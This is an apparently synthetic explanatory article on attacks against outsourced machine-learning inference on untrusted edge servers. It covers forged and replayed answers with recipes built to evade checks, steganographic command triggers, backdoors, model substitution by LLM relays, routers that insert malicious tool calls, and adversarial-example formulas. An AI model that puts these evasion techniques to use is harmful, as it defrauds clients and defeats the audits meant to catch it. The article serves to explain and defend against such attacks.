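# Wrong answers from untrusted edge servers: backdoors, adversarial examples and other attacks on outsourced machine-learning inference

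## Outsourced inference on edge servers and what a correct answer means

Machine-learning inference is the use of a trained model to compute an answer for a new input, such as a label for a photograph or a forecast from sensor readings. In outsourced inference, the model runs on somebody else's computer. The client sends an input over a network, gets an answer back and usually acts on it without any independent way of checking it. Engineers call the computer an edge server when it is close to the client, such as at a mobile-phone mast or in a shop, rather than in a distant data centre (the cloud). A malicious or compromised edge server can return a wrong answer that looks just like a right one.

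Besides the client, outsourced inference involves a model owner, who trained or chose the model and placed it on the server, and an operator, who supplies the hardware and generally earns money from it. *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) treats the model owner as trusted and the operator as suspect. Much of the work on the problem makes the same assumption.

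### The path of a query

A small delivery robot might photograph a road sign and need to identify it. The robot compresses the frame and sends it by radio to a base station, which passes it to an edge server on the same site. *Stochastic Modeling and Resource Dimensioning of Multi-Cellular Edge Intelligent Systems* (2026) models the delay for such a frame in three stages, which are the radio transmission, the wait in the server's queue, and the run of the model. Software on the server unpacks the frame into the array of numbers that the model expects and feeds the array to the model. The answer goes back to the robot, which stops or drives on.

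The model here is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) adjusted during training. For each input it produces a posterior vector, a list of one probability per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. If the robot's frame yields 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for all other classes combined, the predicted class is "stop".

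Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the posterior vector fits the true label. The loss is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. Its gradient lists its rate of change with respect to each parameter, which shows how a small change in that parameter would raise or lower the loss. Anyone who has the model can also compute the gradient with respect to the input's pixels to find which small changes to a picture would push the model towards a mistake.

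### Why the work moves to the edge

Clients outsource inference mainly because their own processors are slow. The networked smart mirrors in *Toward Real-Time Mirrors Intelligence* (2026) took 1,481 milliseconds per image over Wi-Fi when they classified images themselves, 1,007 of which were spent on classification. Moving that step to a stronger machine cut the total to 826 milliseconds, although sending the image took some of the time saved. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) had a pair of robot arms hand over a tape and put it in a box. The arms succeeded in 30% of attempts with a smaller onboard processor and 80% with a data-centre processor over a fast link.

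The case for a nearby server over a distant one is less clear. When Pohland and colleagues added an average one-way network delay of 10 milliseconds to the link to an edge workstation, success fell from 80% to 70%. They ran each onboard test twenty times. If they did the same here, the drop amounts to two attempts, so we can be more confident that the delay reduced success than in the size of the drop. With a faster data-centre processor, success returned to 80% despite the delay.

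In *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction*, Sharma, Akselsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of distance by sending small sensor readings over Telenor's 5G network in Norway to servers in different places. The average round trip took 44.62 milliseconds to an experimental edge server, 47.69 and 48.80 to two cloud regions inside Norway, and 78.49 to one in Sweden. Edge servers can still be slow. In tests in Dallas, Seoul and Nanjing for *Enabling SLO-Aware 5G Multi-Access Edge Computing with SMEC* (2026), the slowest requests had long delays even when nothing else was using the server, and on a busy network in Dallas the median request missed its target.

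Latency is therefore a good reason to use an edge server instead of a weak device or a data centre abroad, but not much of a reason to use one instead of a data centre in the same country. On the Norwegian figures, a client near a domestic cloud region saves only about three milliseconds by using the edge, and takes on its trust problems. Bandwidth is a separate reason to use the edge for camera streams. The robot arms' three cameras needed about 100 megabits per second for lossless video, and compression lowered the success rate.

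### Who owns the machine

A client of a large cloud deals with one company, which guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. By contrast, the survey *Mobile Edge Computing, Fog et al* (2016) describes edge systems as open ecosystems in which different infrastructure owners control different trust domains. According to *Roadmap for Edge AI* (2021), trust in edge nodes is harder to keep and manage than trust in a cloud provider, even though proximity can make a server seem safer.

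Tourani, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2020), in *Democratizing the Edge*, took the idea of edge servers with many owners furthest. In their design, called pervasive edge computing, the pool of servers includes the hardware of internet providers, a coffee shop's wireless routers, and customers' own phones and vehicles. A phone joins by sending a request through its access point to an orchestrator, the software that manages the pool. The orchestrator tells the access point to open a two-way connection to the phone, which then counts as an edge server. This exchange establishes how to reach the phone but gives no evidence that its owner will run the software faithfully. Tourani and colleagues call for a decentralised trust model and warn that a malicious service could alter results.

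Client-owned devices also come and go, which leaves little time for a reputation to form. A server short of capacity may pass the query to another owner's server, much as a phone roams onto a foreign network, so the client may not know whose machine answered. Kumar and colleagues assume this environment and add a service through which clients and servers authenticate each other. Authentication identifies the server that answered, which is useful after a fraud, but does not show what that server computed.

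It is unclear how common such pools are outside papers. The servers in the latency measurements belonged to a telecom operator or came from commercial providers such as Amazon Web Services. A pool of edge servers with many owners is probably best treated as the hard case, which a defence must handle if it is to work regardless of who operates the server.

Edge servers also differ from cloud servers in who has physical access to them. *C8s* (2026), a design for protecting cloud workloads, trusts the company that houses the machine not to tamper with the chips, but doesn't trust the same company to operate the software. The assumption about the chips is reasonable for a large data centre but much harder to defend for a box under a shop counter, and *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) accordingly places edge devices in semi-trusted or untrusted surroundings. One of the adversaries in *Verifiable and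 Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) can copy an unprotected model from the device's flash memory. This theft threatens integrity as well as secrecy, because whoever has the model can compute its gradients.

Two hardware technologies are meant to make up for the missing trust. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The processor blocks even the operating system from accessing that area, and in many designs it also encrypts the memory. Remote attestation gives a distant party a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code is running in a TEE. The signing key derives from a secret in the machine, and the chip's manufacturer certifies the key, so the client can check the statement without trusting the operator.

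Both are weaker against an attacker who can open the machine's case. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between a memory module and its slot to extract secrets from a TEE. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that on Intel's SGX and TDX, two widely used TEE designs, an attacker with this kind of access can steal the attestation key itself and forge the signed statement. The same chip therefore offers better assurance in a guarded data centre than in a stranger's flat. Ordinary attestation does not show which organisation holds the machine, so a client who reads only the attestation cannot tell the two apart.

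### What the client is owed

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a systematization of 120 studies on the security of models offered as services, put the client's side of the bargain into a formula. They call the property service integrity, and its first condition is

∀x ∈ X: D(S(x), M∗(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a query and X is the workload, the range of queries under consideration; the sign ∀ means that the condition must hold for every one of them. M∗ is the model that the client contracted for, and M∗(x) is its output on x. S is the function that actually serves requests, which takes in everything that happens between the arrival of the query and the departure of the answer, whether or not a model plays any part in it. D is a measure of distance between two outputs, on which the parties agree in their contract. The tolerance ε is there because the same model gives slightly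 different numbers on different hardware, or when the server processes requests in batches. (Papers on adversarial examples use the same letter for the largest change an attacker may make to an input, which is an unrelated quantity.)

Zhou and colleagues wrote this for language models, where S(x) and M∗(x) are probability distributions over whole generated texts. They add a second condition, that the bill must match the number of tokens (the units of text that such models process) consumed. The first condition also works for a classifier, since a posterior vector is a probability distribution over classes. Suppose the contract defines D as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors and sets ε at 0.02. For the robot's frame, the agreed model returns 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. An honest server with a different processor returns 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03, a distance of 0.01, and passes.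 A server that swaps the first two entries returns 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03, a distance of 0.83, and fails.

A server can still change the predicted class without exceeding the tolerance when the agreed model's top two scores are close. If the model gives 0.49 for "stop" and 0.48 for "speed limit", a server can return 0.48 and 0.49 instead and stay within a distance of 0.01. A stricter contract could also require the same predicted class, but an honest server would then sometimes fail because of rounding alone.

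In practice, the client sees S(x) but not M∗(x). If it could compute M∗(x) with little computation, it would hardly need the server. Zhou and colleagues say that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect a violation. Every check on an edge server is in some way an attempt to obtain M∗(x), or evidence about it, with less computation than running the model takes.

### Three doubts about one answer

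The robot can trust the answer "stop" only if the server computed it honestly, the server used the robot's own frame, and the agreed model is sound. A defence that ensures one of these conditions may not help with the others.

Honest computation differs slightly from service integrity. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the client to verify that a claimed output y came from running an input x through all the layers of the model with the agreed parameters. Zhou and colleagues' formula for service integrity concerns only the output. A server that returned a stored answer that happened to match the agreed model's output within ε would satisfy the formula but fail Jin and colleagues' test. For the robot at the crossing, only the output matters, but many checks examine the process instead because evidence about it is often easier to get.

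The input can be in doubt even when nobody is malicious. Tourani and colleagues propose that when several cars film the same accident from slightly different angles, the edge server should compute one annotation and reuse it for all of them. This saves a good deal of work, but some cars receive an answer about another car's picture. A hostile server can alter the frame before the model runs. *Trustworthy Edge AI* notes that an adversary can distort results by manipulating the input stream, without changing the model. The formula covers this case, provided that x stands for the frame the client sent. If an auditor relies on the server's record of x, the auditor will run the agreed model on the altered frame, get the same output the server returned, and find a distance of zero.

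The problem may also arise before the client sends anything. If a vandal puts a misleading sticker on the road sign, the robot photographs the sign with the sticker on it, and a faithful server returns the agreed model's answer for that picture. Service integrity is then intact, and the server is not at fault.

The formula does not measure whether the model itself is sound. Suppose someone slipped doctored pictures into the model owner's training data, so that the finished model reads any stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. The model owner supplies the model without noticing the backdoor, and the edge server runs it exactly as supplied. S and M∗ are then the same function, so the distance is zero for every query, even though the robot drives past a stop sign. The distance is also zero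 when an honest server runs a model that misreads one sign in twenty through ordinary error. Zhou and colleagues therefore classify backdoors under a separate goal, behavioural integrity, and usually trace them to the supply chain of data and models.

If the operator instead plants the backdoor in the server's copy after delivery, S differs from M∗, but perhaps only on pictures with the trigger. A client who tests the service with ordinary photographs will then not detect the difference. The definition requires S to match M∗ "for every query", and no finite set of test pictures can fully establish that.

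### Who falsifies, and where

Jin and colleagues describe a "misbehaving or compromised" provider, and the two words cover people with rather different aims. A malicious operator wants particular wrong answers, has physical access to the machine, and can take as long as needed, even to attack a TEE physically. A compromised server belongs to an honest operator, but an intruder has broken into it. The intruder may control all the software without having physical access to the hardware, so a TEE is more likely to stop that attacker. The operator also has good reason to help with the investigation. A rogue employee falls somewhere between the two, with legitimate access and an employer who would object.

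An operator who cheats to save money does not care which answers are wrong and would prefer that nobody notice. Jin and colleagues give the examples of running a cheaper model than the agreed one and returning cached replies to similar queries. Audits of commercial language-model services have found outputs that differ from those of the reference model. Because this operator must cheat on many queries to save much money, occasional random checks may well be enough to deter it. They would do much less against an attacker who needs a wrong answer on only one chosen frame.

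Anyone who controls the server can alter the query before it reaches the model, change the model itself, or overwrite the answer after the model has run.

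## How a server can falsify the answer directly

An edge server can return a wrong answer without altering the client's query or the agreed model. It can skip the model and send back something else, run the model and edit the output, or run a different model. These attacks take little skill in machine learning, since the attacker only needs control of the software that sends the reply. In *CheckNet*, Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung (2019) divided such attackers into "lazy" ones, who want to avoid the computation, and "hard-working" ones, who run the model in full and then change the result.

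### Answers without the model

A random answer takes the least computation of any wrong answer, because the server doesn't run the model at all. In Comiter and colleagues' version, the server draws each output number from a distribution that matches the values the model normally produces, so the reply has the right length and a plausible range. The answer has nothing to do with the client's picture, and with ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten. A client with some feedback on whether answers are correct would soon notice, so this attack probably suits an operator who mixes a few random answers in with honest ones, for instance when the server is overloaded.

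In a replay, the server returns an answer that the agreed model computed earlier for another input. This also avoids all the computation of inference, and the client now gets a genuine posterior vector. On a camera stream, the replayed answer will often be correct as well. If the delivery robot sends ten frames a second while it waits at a crossing, the label for one frame will usually fit the next, and a server that runs the model on one frame in ten avoids about 90% of the computation. The errors occur just after the scene changes, when the robot most needs a fresh answer.

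An attacker can also use replay to produce a particular wrong answer. A server that has processed a photo of a real speed-limit sign can keep the resulting vector and send it whenever the robot photographs a stop sign. The agreed model produced that vector, so the robot can't detect the attack by inspecting the vector alone.

In experiments by Comiter and colleagues, replays were the hardest attack to detect. They attacked two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and scored their own detection method on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On MobileNet, a network designed for phones, the method scored 0.98 against random answers, 0.95 against edited ones and 0.88 against replays. On the older AlexNet, it scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.87. One part of the method checks for internally inconsistent outputs, which doesn't help against replays,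 so only the part that compares the output with the query can catch them.

### Switching the prediction

In prediction switching, the server runs the agreed model on the client's input and then overwrites the posterior vector. This saves no computation, but it lets the attacker return any answer they choose. They can even falsify the answer to a single query and answer all the others honestly.

Kumar and colleagues call the attack naive if the attacker changes the vector with no attempt to avoid detection, for example by exchanging the two highest probabilities. In an advanced switch, the attacker expects a check and shapes the forgery to get past it. One of their recipes starts from the average of the two highest probabilities, p₁ for the true class and p₂ for the runner-up:

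μ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

The server then returns μ − δ for the true class and μ + δ for the runner-up, where δ is very small, such as 0.01% of μ. The runner-up now ranks first by 2δ, and the probabilities still add up to one.

Suppose the agreed model gives a frame 0.62 for "stop", 0.30 for "speed limit" and 0.08 for everything else. The average of the top two is 0.46, and 0.01% of that is 0.000046. The last column of the table gives the distance from the honest vector, again measured as half the sum of the absolute differences.

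| Answer returned | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | Other | Label | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | stop | 0 |
| Naive switch | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 | speed limit | 0.32 |
| Advanced switch | 0.459954 | 0.460046 | 0.08 | speed limit | 0.160046 |

The swap moves the answer by the full gap between the top two classes, and the averaging moves it by just over half the gap. No forgery that changes the label can move the answer appreciably less on this measure, because shifting probability from the top class to the runner-up narrows the gap by twice the amount shifted. With the earlier tolerance of 0.02, an averaged forgery passes whenever the model's top two scores are a little less than 0.04 apart, while a swap passes only when they are within 0.02. The gap for the frame in the table is far above both limits, but the client can't measure how far the answer moved without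 the honest vector.

A client that receives only the label is even worse off. The naive switch and the advanced one both return "speed limit", as would an honest server if the robot had photographed a real speed-limit sign, so the client cannot tell these cases apart from the message alone. It needs other evidence, such as a map of the road signs, the labels of neighbouring frames or another model's answer. Neighbouring frames help little if the server switches all their labels too.

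Seeing the whole vector helps the client detect falsification a little. The swapped vector looks normal, since a model could easily return those numbers for a slightly blurred speed-limit sign. The averaged vector is odder because ties to three decimal places are presumably rare in honest answers, and a client that got several in an hour would have reason to be suspicious. An attacker can make this pattern less obvious by varying δ, but that slightly increases the distance.

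A client may also refuse to act on uncertain answers. A robot that requires a top probability of at least 0.5 would reject the advanced switch in the table, which scores 0.46, but accept the naive switch, which scores 0.62. The forgery closest to the honest vector is therefore not always the most likely to fool the client, and an attacker would want to know which check the client applies.

Kumar and colleagues' other advanced switch targets a client that compares the answer with a verification model, a small trusted model running in a TEE. The attacker trains a similar small model and uses it to find a wrong answer as close as possible to the service model's real output. For this switch, Kumar and colleagues assume a strong attacker who has the service model's parameters and knows how the defence works, but can't see or interrupt the computation inside the TEE.

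### Falsifying on a hidden signal

A server that falsifies every answer will soon lose its clients, so a patient attacker needs a way to choose when to do it. *Towards Trustworthy Outsourced Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposed an attack based on steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph. The attack lets the server produce wrong predictions in a "command-and-control fashion". In security, "command and control" refers to the way an intruder sends orders to machines they control. The paper reports that the attack was invisible in experiments on standard datasets, and it offers a countermeasure that uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

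In a simple attack of this type, an accomplice could change the last binary digit of certain pixels in a picture so that the digits spell out an agreed code. No human viewer would notice the change. A few lines of software on the server would check each incoming picture for the code. If the code was present, the server would replace the model's prediction with a different one. Otherwise, it would return the model's prediction unchanged.

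This behaves much like a backdoor, with the hidden code as its trigger, but ordinary software outside the model produces the wrong answer instead of the model's parameters. An inspector who examines the parameters, or who copies the model from the server and tests it elsewhere, will therefore find a clean model. The trigger can also be much fainter, because software can read exact digits, whereas a neural network has to learn to react to a pattern. Testing with random pictures will almost certainly miss the trigger. If the code is 64 binary digits long, a picture with random digits in those places has about one chance in 18 quintillion of setting it off.

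The attack has weaknesses that a backdoor in the agreed model lacks. When a picture contains the code, the served answer differs from the agreed model's answer, so anyone who runs the agreed model on the same picture will find the discrepancy. Most lossy compression would also scramble the last digits of the pixels, so the accomplice would need to hide the code in a way that survives compression or have access to the frame after compression.

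An operator who only wants to decide when to cheat may not need steganography. The server's software can use the time of day, the client's account or a count of requests as its signal. A code hidden in the picture helps when whoever chooses the moment has no other way to signal the server, or wants to leave no trace of using one.

### Serving a cheaper model

In model substitution, the server runs the query on a cheaper model than the one it is supposed to use, and the operator keeps the difference in running costs. Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough* that inference costs fall steeply when a model is smaller or quantized, and that the risk of detection has so far been low. Quantization stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers. A common form converts 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which cuts their storage to a quarter.

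Most of the answers the client sees are right. Suppose the agreed classifier is correct on 95% of pictures and the substitute on 91%. The client would need about two hundred labelled pictures to detect the drop with reasonable confidence, and in ordinary use it has none. The extra errors also tend to fall on hard pictures, where the client already half expects mistakes.

Providers may substitute models for reasons besides money. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* mentions providers that quietly serve altered variants to change a model's behaviour, and providers that reroute queries when they detect a test. Bruckner sorts dishonest providers by how hard they try to hide. An oblivious provider substitutes the model regardless of what clients send. A filtering provider recognises known test questions and sends those to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries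 to reproduce the genuine model's pattern of answers on any question.

Bruckner argues that emulating a model is self-defeating, because matching it on arbitrary questions amounts to running it. This is persuasive for language models, whose output is open-ended, but less so for a classifier with ten classes. Engineers routinely train small models to copy a large one's outputs, and such a copy can give the same label on most ordinary pictures with a fraction of the computation.

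### What audits of commercial services have found

The field evidence of misreporting reviewed here comes from services that offer language models, and most of the motives it points to are economic. None of these audits covered image classifiers or edge servers. Researchers carried out the switching and replay attacks described above on their own test models. The audits show that companies and individuals in the server's position sometimes alter what they deliver, but they don't measure how often edge servers falsify labels.

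In an early measurement from the summer of 2024, reported in *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints (the network addresses at which providers serve a model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the parameters of these models, the researchers could statistically compare each endpoint's answers with the original model's. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the answers followed a different distribution. Gao and colleagues note that providers may quantize a model, fine-tune it (train it further) or add a watermark to its text, possibly without telling anyone. A client who paid for the original does not get the agreed model in any of these cases, although adding a watermark is hardly fraud.

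In July 2026, Bruckner audited 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. He asked each model trivial questions with one-word answers, such as a request for a random number. Models favor certain answers to such questions, and which answers they favor differs from model to model. He then compared the answers from 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. This threshold is fairly low, since a typical pair of different models differs much more, so the ten pairs are better read as candidates for investigation than as confirmed substitutions.

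Bruckner's most striking case is Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as a proprietary model. Its answers were as close to those of an openly available Qwen model as two batches of answers from a single model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and does not allege fraud. He lists updated parameters, approved quantization and caching as innocent causes of deviations in general.

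The same audit included a search for replayed answers. A server that replays would return the same reply every time, almost instantly. In 2,040 cases a model gave the same answer every time, which is common for such simple questions. Only 14 of those were unusually fast for that model, and none was fast enough to suggest a stored reply. Replay seems to have been rare on that marketplace, at least for short questions that nobody else was likely to have asked in the same words.

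Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays, which are resellers that forward a client's requests to the companies that run the models. Ten of the relays charged less than the official price. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the genuine model answers correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten cheap relays, and two of the other ten, differed in accuracy from the official service for at least one model. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best. At one cheap relay, Claude Opus 5 got 41% of its answers right, against 100% through the official service, and the gap was almost as large when the researchers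 repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

A relay may add its own instructions to every request, which can lower a genuine model's accuracy, so a gap in accuracy does not identify its cause. In a pilot, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing. Some errors are harder to explain this way. One relay that charged the official price answered some requests for GPT-6 Astra as if the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. Wu and colleagues consider this consistent with part of the traffic going to an older model, though they can't say which.

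The absence of a gap is also weak evidence that a server is honest. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model. Their test caught the relay in only 4% of simulations when it replaced a quarter of the answers, and in 78% when it replaced half. When the substitute came from a weaker model family, the test caught every simulated relay that replaced a quarter of the answers. An operator who replaces a small share of answers with those of a similar model can apparently go undetected for some time.

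Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Only one of them let clients see their balance, and it charged for the extra tokens. Hidden instructions or false accounting could explain the excess.

The closest case in these studies to a server deliberately returning a specific wrong answer involves routers for software agents. An agent is a program that carries out commands, known as tool calls, that a language model writes, and a router passes messages between the two. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu (2026) examined such routers for malicious behaviour. According to a summary in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 9 of 428 routers (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls, 2 adapted their behaviour to evade detection and 18 misused passwords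 or keys that passed through them.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the agent doesn't notice. The router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so it can read every message. It can replace one package name in an installation command with the similar-looking name of a malicious package, and the reply it passes on is still formally valid. It can make this change only when a chosen keyword appears, or only after a certain number of requests, so an auditor with a limited set of test questions sees normal behaviour. An edge server is in the same position. Encryption protects the robot's frame from eavesdroppers on the radio link, but the server has to decrypt the frame to classify it, and it writes the answer itself.

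Wu and colleagues also looked for inserted content in 3,332 responses from relays and confirmed none. This is compatible with Liu's result. Their requests were harmless, stand-alone questions about code and software installation, with no passwords to steal and no agent to execute the reply, so an attacker waiting for a worthwhile target would have had no reason to act. Chance could also explain the result, because if about 2% of relays inserted malicious content, a sample of 20 relays would include none of them roughly two times in three.

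## Altering the query: adversarial examples

An operator can cause a wrong answer by changing the input image, without altering the agreed model or its output. The crudest way is to swap the image for another. If the robot sends a frame of a stop sign and the server gives the model a photograph of a speed-limit sign instead, the model correctly returns "speed limit" and the robot drives past the stop sign. The operator can also keep the robot's frame and shift its pixel values slightly, by amounts computed for that frame, until the model misclassifies it. The altered frame, called an adversarial example, usually looks the same as the original to a person and works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

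### Why a small change is enough

A model receives a picture as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software often rescales the values to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the model. Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε, which is usually the largest change allowed to any single value. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

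Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why so small a budget can be enough. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Say that a positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". An attacker who knows the weights can lower every value that has a positive weight by ε, and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score down. With n input values and weights of average size m, the score falls by

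ε × m × n

For 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, that comes to about 0.96. Each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier of this kind, turns a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A frame that scores 0.5 gets a probability of 62% for "stop". After the attack it scores −0.46, so the probability drops to 39% and the label changes.

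Random changes of the same size shift the score far less. If the attacker raises or lowers each value by 8/255 at random, about half of the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they largely cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical net shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.017, which moves the 62% by less than half a percentage point. The chosen change shifts the score √n times as much, which is about 55 times here and about 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A model can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail on a much fainter change that an attacker has computed.

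Goodfellow and colleagues tried this attack on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Changes that large are visible, but people can still read the digits. They also tested whether training on random noise would help a neural network resist the attack. A network trained with random changes of plus or minus ε still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

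Neural networks are not linear, so the sum above may not fully apply to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are vulnerable in the same way because designers choose nearly linear components, which make networks easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version. The line crossed many separate linear pieces, and tended to cross more of them in the attack's direction than in random directions. That rules out a single linear response around each picture, but neighbouring pieces may still have similar slopes, and many small pushes can add up without exact linearity. The linear case probably explains why high-dimensional inputs give an attacker so much room better than it describes what happens inside a particular network.

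### Computing the change

For a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its true class, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so each pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction makes the true class look less likely.

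Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled CIFAR-10 pictures, then altered them so that a network misclassified 87%. The network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A robot that refuses to act on a top probability below 0.5 would presumably have accepted most of those answers. The agreed model itself produced these posterior vectors, so they also lack the near-ties that can reveal an averaged forgery.

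An attack of this kind is untargeted, since any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the class that the model should return, such as "speed limit", and writes it as t. The loss now measures how badly the output fits t, so the attacker wants to lower it, and the sign in the formula changes:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

A single large step can overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In its untargeted and targeted forms, the step from xₖ to xₖ₊₁ is

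xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, t)) )

The step size α is usually well below ε. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value, and implementations also keep every value within the valid range for a pixel. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, four upward steps bring it to about 0.531, the edge of the budget. A fifth step would take it to about 0.539, so the projection returns it to 0.531.

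The sign in the targeted step is easy to get wrong. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, print the step as it appears here, with a minus sign and a step size. Kumar and colleagues' formula for the same attack measures the loss against the target class but adds the gradient's sign instead of subtracting it, which would move the picture away from the class the attacker wants. It also omits the step size, so each step would change every value by a full unit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the projection would then put every value at the edge of its budget each time, which defeats the purpose of small steps. These errors may be only in the printed text, but anyone who reimplements the attack should use the versions above.

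Projected gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change within the budget. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do significantly better, but concede that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

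Some attacks look for the smallest change that works instead of fixing a budget in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use one that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared distance between the two pictures. The second, ℓ, falls as the target class's raw score (before the model converts scores to probabilities) rises above the highest score of any other class, and the constant c balances the two terms. The attacker chooses how large this lead must be. A small lead gives a picture that the model only just misclassifies, while a larger one requires a somewhat bigger change to the picture and makes the model more confident in its mistake, so a client can't defend itself simply by requiring higher confidence.

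### Attacks without the parameters

All these formulas need the model's gradients, and so its parameters. An attacker who has the parameters is called a white-box attacker, and one who doesn't is a black-box attacker.

A black-box attacker can train a similar model, compute an adversarial example for it, and hope that it transfers to the target model. This works surprisingly often, even between models with different designs and training data, but usually less well than a direct attack. In one comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed for that kind of network and 40.9% of those computed for a second network trained to resist attack.

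An attacker who can send pictures to the real model and read its scores doesn't need a substitute model. The attacker tries small changes to a picture, keeps those that lower the true class's score, and repeats. This takes many queries, and a client or operator who watches the traffic may notice a long run of nearly identical pictures.

Keeping the parameters secret therefore helps only to a degree. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it classified 46% of pictures correctly under white-box attack and 64% under the black-box and transfer attacks they tried. An edge operator normally holds the model, so it does not need black-box or transfer attacks. These are useful to attackers elsewhere on the query's path, or to an operator whose copy of the model runs inside a TEE.

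### Who makes the change

An attacker can alter the scene before the robot takes its picture, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. The attacker can't see the exact frame in advance, because distance, angle and light will differ each time a robot passes. The change has to work across all those frames, so it is usually much more visible than a change of 8/255 per value. The attacker may have the model's parameters if the model owner has published them, and otherwise has to rely on transfer. No clean copy of the picture exists, so a trusted second model would also receive a picture with the sticker in it.

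On an unprotected link, an attacker on the network can read the exact frame the robot sent, alter it and forward it to the server. The robot's stored frame stays clean, but an honest server's records will contain a picture that the robot never took. Authenticated encryption stops this attack between the two ends of the connection, because the receiver detects any change when it decrypts the message. It doesn't stop relays where the connection ends, such as the resellers described earlier. A network attacker usually lacks the service model's parameters, and if the frame goes through lossy compression again, the attacker's change has to survive that too.

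The server's operator is in the strongest position because they have access to the exact array of numbers that the model will receive. Their change doesn't have to survive compression, or even rounding to whole pixel values. Kumar and colleagues assume the same strong attacker here as for prediction switching. The main inconvenience is time, since a single adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the model, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

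The robot's copy of the frame again stays clean, and the operator can keep either the clean or the altered version on the server. The clean version would expose the fraud, but if the operator keeps the altered one, an audit that relies on the server's records will miss it, as explained earlier. An auditor should therefore get the frame from the client.

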